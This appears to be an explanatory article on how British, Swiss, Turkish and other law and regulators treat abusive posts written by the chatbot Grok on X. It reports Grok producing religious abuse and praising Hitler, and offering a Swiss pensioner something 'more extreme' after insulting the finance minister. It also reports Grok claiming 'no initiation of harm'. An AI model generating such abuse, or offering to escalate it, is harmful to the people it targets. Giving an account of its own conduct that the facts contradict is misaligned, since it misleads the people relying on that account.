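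The law would treat four hypothetical Grok replies differently. The first is an obscene joke about a Hindu god. The free-speech protection covers it, however hurtful it is. The second calls all Muslims filth. The protection probably doesn't apply, because the reply attacks people rather than a belief. But the reply is abusive without being threatening, so it would not be the religious offence in London. It could be in Belfast, and also in Glasgow if the prosecution could prove intent. The third adds a slur against Pakistanis. The racial offence may then apply, and the prosecution need only show that hatred was likely in the circumstances. The fourth tells readers to burn down a mosque. That is threatening, so the case would depend on whether somebody intended to stir up hatred.

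Sky News described the posts both as "profanities about Islam and Hinduism" and as "racist vitriol", which would fall under different laws. If the posts were only profanities about the two faiths, they were probably legal under the hatred offences in England and Wales. If they attacked people's ethnic or national origin, they may not have been. Even if the remarks were aimed at Muslims and Hindus, as Greenberg wrote, that would not make them racial in law. Courts treat Jews and Sikhs as ethnic groups as well as religious ones, but Muslims come from too many nations to count as an ethnic group, and the same is probably true of Hindus.

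In 2024, a court jailed Lucy Connolly for 31 months over a single X post about setting fire to hotels that housed asylum seekers, even though she had deleted it within hours. She had pleaded guilty to intending to stir up racial hatred. A case over Grok's posts would be difficult for the same reason as in India, because prosecutors would have to find a person with the necessary state of mind. In a racial hatred case, xAI could argue that nobody at the company had read the reply, but only if it also had no reason to suspect what the material was like. It could hardly claim that after Grok praised Hitler in July 2025.

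Unlike criminal law, the Online Safety Act addresses this problem. X must treat a post as illegal if there are reasonable grounds to infer that every element of an offence is present, including intent. For content made by a bot, the platform must consider the state of mind of the person who can be assumed to control it, so a moderator could not simply reply that Grok has no intentions. But the Act doesn't specify whether the person in control of a chatbot is the user giving one instruction or the company that built it, and for Grok the answer could decide the case. The user is the more natural choice when the request calls for hatred. If the user asked only for a rude joke and Grok added the racism, the moderator would have to consider xAI's intent, which would be very hard to show.

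Other offences could apply when Grok's reply is directed at a particular person. Suppose a family in Leicester posts photographs of Diwali, and a stranger tags Grok underneath and asks for something to upset them. The offence of intentionally causing distress has a religiously aggravated form with a maximum sentence of two years. The protection for ridiculing religion covers only the hatred offences, so a joke that the stranger could safely have posted elsewhere might be criminal when posted under the family's photographs to upset them. The family could also complain to X under the Act, as could Hindus without an X account, because the Act extends complaint rights to members of a group that the content targets.

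### Ofcom and X from March to October

Ofcom was already studying Grok when the vulgar requests began. Ofcom announced an audit of X and Grok on 17 February, according to a timeline by Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2023, since updated) says that its researchers would use their own accounts to observe Grok on X during February and March. This was for the January investigation into sexualised images. The researchers may well have seen the vulgar trend as it happened, but Ofcom has not said so.

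On 15 May, Ofcom (2026) accepted three public commitments from X on illegal hate and terror content. X would take no more than 24 hours on average to review posts that British users reported through its special reporting tool, and would review at least 85% of them within 48 hours. It would also consult expert groups about its reporting system and block access in Britain to accounts run by banned terrorist organisations. The deadlines apply only to reviewing posts, so X can meet them and still leave a post up. The Good Law Project, a campaign group whose complaint had preceded the deal, nevertheless presented the deadlines as promises to remove the content.

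The two targets also allow long delays. If X received 100 reports, reviewed 85 of them in six hours and took five days to review the other 15, its average would be about 23 hours and it would meet both targets. The commitments would not have done much about the March posts either. X quickly deleted those that Sky News flagged, and the targets apply only after somebody has reported a post, so they do not stop Grok from writing one.

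Iman Atta, Tell MAMA's director, "cautiously" welcomed the promise of a better relationship with X and said the test would be what X delivered. Ofcom named eight organisations that had given it evidence, including Tell MAMA and two Jewish groups. None of the eight was a Hindu group, though the list was not necessarily complete. Ofcom mentioned antisemitic and anti-Muslim material but not abuse of Hindus.

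The March posts do not appear to have prompted the deal. Ofcom had begun its review of hate and terror content in December 2025, and in its May statement it stressed attacks on British Jews and did not mention the vulgar requests. Ofcom also told the news service MLex that the commitments were separate from the Grok investigation (Figueiredo, *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says*, 2026). One of the groups may still have sent Ofcom a vulgar reply about Islam. When a member of the public asked for the evidence, Ofcom released some of it and withheld the rest, citing legal limits on disclosure and its need to deliberate in private (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026).

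In June, after riots in Belfast, Ofcom reminded social networks of their duties on hateful content, according to Cooper's *After Belfast riots, UK reminds social platforms they're obligated to remove hateful* (2026). Ofcom warned X about illegal hate and terror content on 14 October, after receiving the first quarterly report under the May deal (Ofcom, 2026). X had met its speed targets, but the same material seemed to be reappearing on the platform, according to Punto Informatico's *Contenuti illegali su X*. Ofcom had also heard mixed accounts of X's work with outside experts, and it planned to check X's figures with its own tests.

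Ofcom gave an update on the Grok investigation the same day. It had found that some users could see pornography on X without proving their age, and X had fixed this. Ofcom then set aside the question of whether X had met its duties to protect children, without making a finding, to concentrate on illegal content and how X handles complaints. The News International described this as a new phase, in which Ofcom would decide whether X had met its duties.

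Hatred is a kind of illegal content, so the narrower investigation could in principle cover the March posts. But Ofcom's case page describes an inquiry into intimate images and child sexual abuse material, and doesn't mention religion or requests for vulgarity. Neither do the two press accounts of the October update. More than half a year after Sky News reported that Ofcom was aware of the posts, there was no published sign that it had examined them.

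### The Swiss finance minister's complaint

The clearest legal test of the trend of asking Grok for vulgar roasts comes from Switzerland and concerns Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, who had held the country's rotating presidency in 2025. On 10 March 2026, a day after British MPs questioned X, a Swiss pensioner asked Grok in German for a vulgar roast of her. The Swiss news site Watson called such roasts the latest gimmick among X users, in a report collected in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1437*.

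Grok's reply used expletives about Keller-Sutter and her work. Hirt and Luthi report in *Swiss finance minister sues for defamation over Grok-created post* that Grok then offered to write something more extreme, or something about another target. That offer is hard to reconcile with Grok's claim in Britain the same week that there had been "no initiation of harm" on its side. The pensioner had deleted the exchange by 12 March and later told the newspaper Tages-Anzeiger that it had been a "harmless technical exercise" to see what Grok could do.

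Keller-Sutter's criminal complaint against persons unknown, for defamation and insult, became public on 1 April. Her spokesperson said she wanted to defend the government's reputation and take a stand against misogyny. Swissinfo's *Criminal investigation launched after Swiss minister’s chatbot misogyny complaint* reports that the Bern public prosecutor's office then confirmed it had opened an investigation.

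The complaint named nobody, so prosecutors had to decide who had committed the offence. The pensioner is the obvious suspect, since he chose the target and asked for vulgar and sexualised language. The ministry also wanted prosecutors to examine whether those responsible at X had made Grok available knowing, or even intending, that people could use it to commit crimes, or whether they had breached a duty of care.

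Swiss law has a rule for offences committed through the media that could help X. Normally only the author is liable. If the author can't be identified, or can't be tried in Switzerland, liability passes to the person responsible for the publication. That person faces up to three years in prison or a financial penalty for intentionally failing to stop an illegal publication, and a fine for failing through negligence. If a court applied the rule to X and treated the pensioner as the author, it could convict him but not the company. X would be at greater legal risk if the court decided that he had not really written the insult. The post would then have no human author, and the court would have to decide whether the rule for missing authors covers text written by a machine.

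In *KI ohne Verantwortung?*, the German legal scholars Beck and Nussbaum (2026) raise a similar problem about Grok's sexualised images. They argue that the scandal went beyond individual misconduct because one platform controlled how the images were designed, generated and distributed, an argument that also applies to text. They ask how far the people who run such a platform, including Musk, can be held criminally liable.

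Some objections concern free speech. Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, of the Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee, told the broadcaster Swissinfo for *Swiss government minister files digital abuse complaint against AI chatbot Grok* that freedom of expression also covers "offensive, shocking or disturbing" statements, above all about politicians. His phrase closely follows a 1976 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, whose rulings bind Switzerland. He accepted that the outcome under Swiss law would depend on the exact message. The ministry answered that vulgar insults are a crime in Switzerland and fall outside free expression.

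Simone Eymann of the Public Discourse Foundation, a Swiss group that works against online hate, supported the complaint. She said that abuse can drive its targets out of public life, and that insults that used to take time and effort now take seconds. There was also a diplomatic risk, because the Trump administration has imposed sanctions on people involved in European regulation of technology companies.

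Swissinfo also cited survey results showing that in 2024 about 60% of Americans thought free expression should cover statements that insult minorities, but only a minority thought AI models should be able to generate content that offends their own religion. Many people evidently hold a chatbot to a stricter standard than a person, a distinction that the British hatred offences do not make.

Keller-Sutter first spoke publicly about the investigation about a week after it became known. She told the broadcaster SRF that the matter was "of criminal relevance", according to Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister fights for ‘decency’ against Grok*. No charge or ruling has come to light since.

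Keller-Sutter's case would be only a partial precedent for Muslims or Hindus, because insult and defamation laws protect the honour of identifiable people, not religions. Swiss law separately makes it a crime to publicly and maliciously mock other people's religious beliefs, which carries a financial penalty, or to incite hatred because of race or religion. An obscene joke about a god that was legal in England could therefore be a crime in Switzerland, if prosecutors could identify a person who had acted maliciously. None of the reports on her case mentions a complaint of this kind.

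### Turkey's order of July 2025

In July 2025, eight months before the March posts, a Turkish court blocked access to a series of Grok's messages on X that it said had insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Islamic religious values, according to Dawn's *Grok under fire for posts praising Hitler, insulting Islam* (2025). The order left the rest of Grok available.

To block a post, a court only has to find that the words are unlawful. It doesn't have to decide who wrote them or what the writer intended, the two questions that make it hard to apply criminal law to Grok in Britain, India and Switzerland. Turkish law also makes it easier to find a post unlawful, because it punishes people who publicly degrade the religious values of part of the population if this could disturb public peace, and has a separate offence of insulting the president.

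The same features make the order a doubtful model. Turkish prosecutors have used the law on insulting the president against thousands of critics, and a court that can remove mockery of a religion without identifying an author can remove satire just as quickly. The order also covered both kinds of insult, so it doesn't show that the court would have acted over religion alone.

Grok also insulted Polish politicians, including Prime Minister Donald Tusk. In response, Poland's digitisation minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said that week that the government would report xAI to the European Commission, which can investigate how large platforms manage the risks from such posts across the European Union.

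### Coverage in Pakistan and the Gulf

The March story reached Muslim-majority countries. Pakistan's ARY News carried the Reuters report on 8 March, and GDN Online, a news site in Bahrain, ran the same text. The report's opening paragraphs did not mention that Grok had abused Islam. Gulf News, a Dubai newspaper with many Muslim and Indian readers, ran Ilsley's article, which was entirely about football.

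It is unclear whether any government in these countries responded. Users in Pakistan would have had the most to fear from an official response, because the country's penal code allows the death penalty for insulting the Prophet Muhammad, and courts there have passed death sentences over messages on social media. A user in Lahore who asked Grok to be vulgar about Islam could have faced a capital charge regardless of Grok's reply, while a user in London who did the same risked little more than a deleted post.
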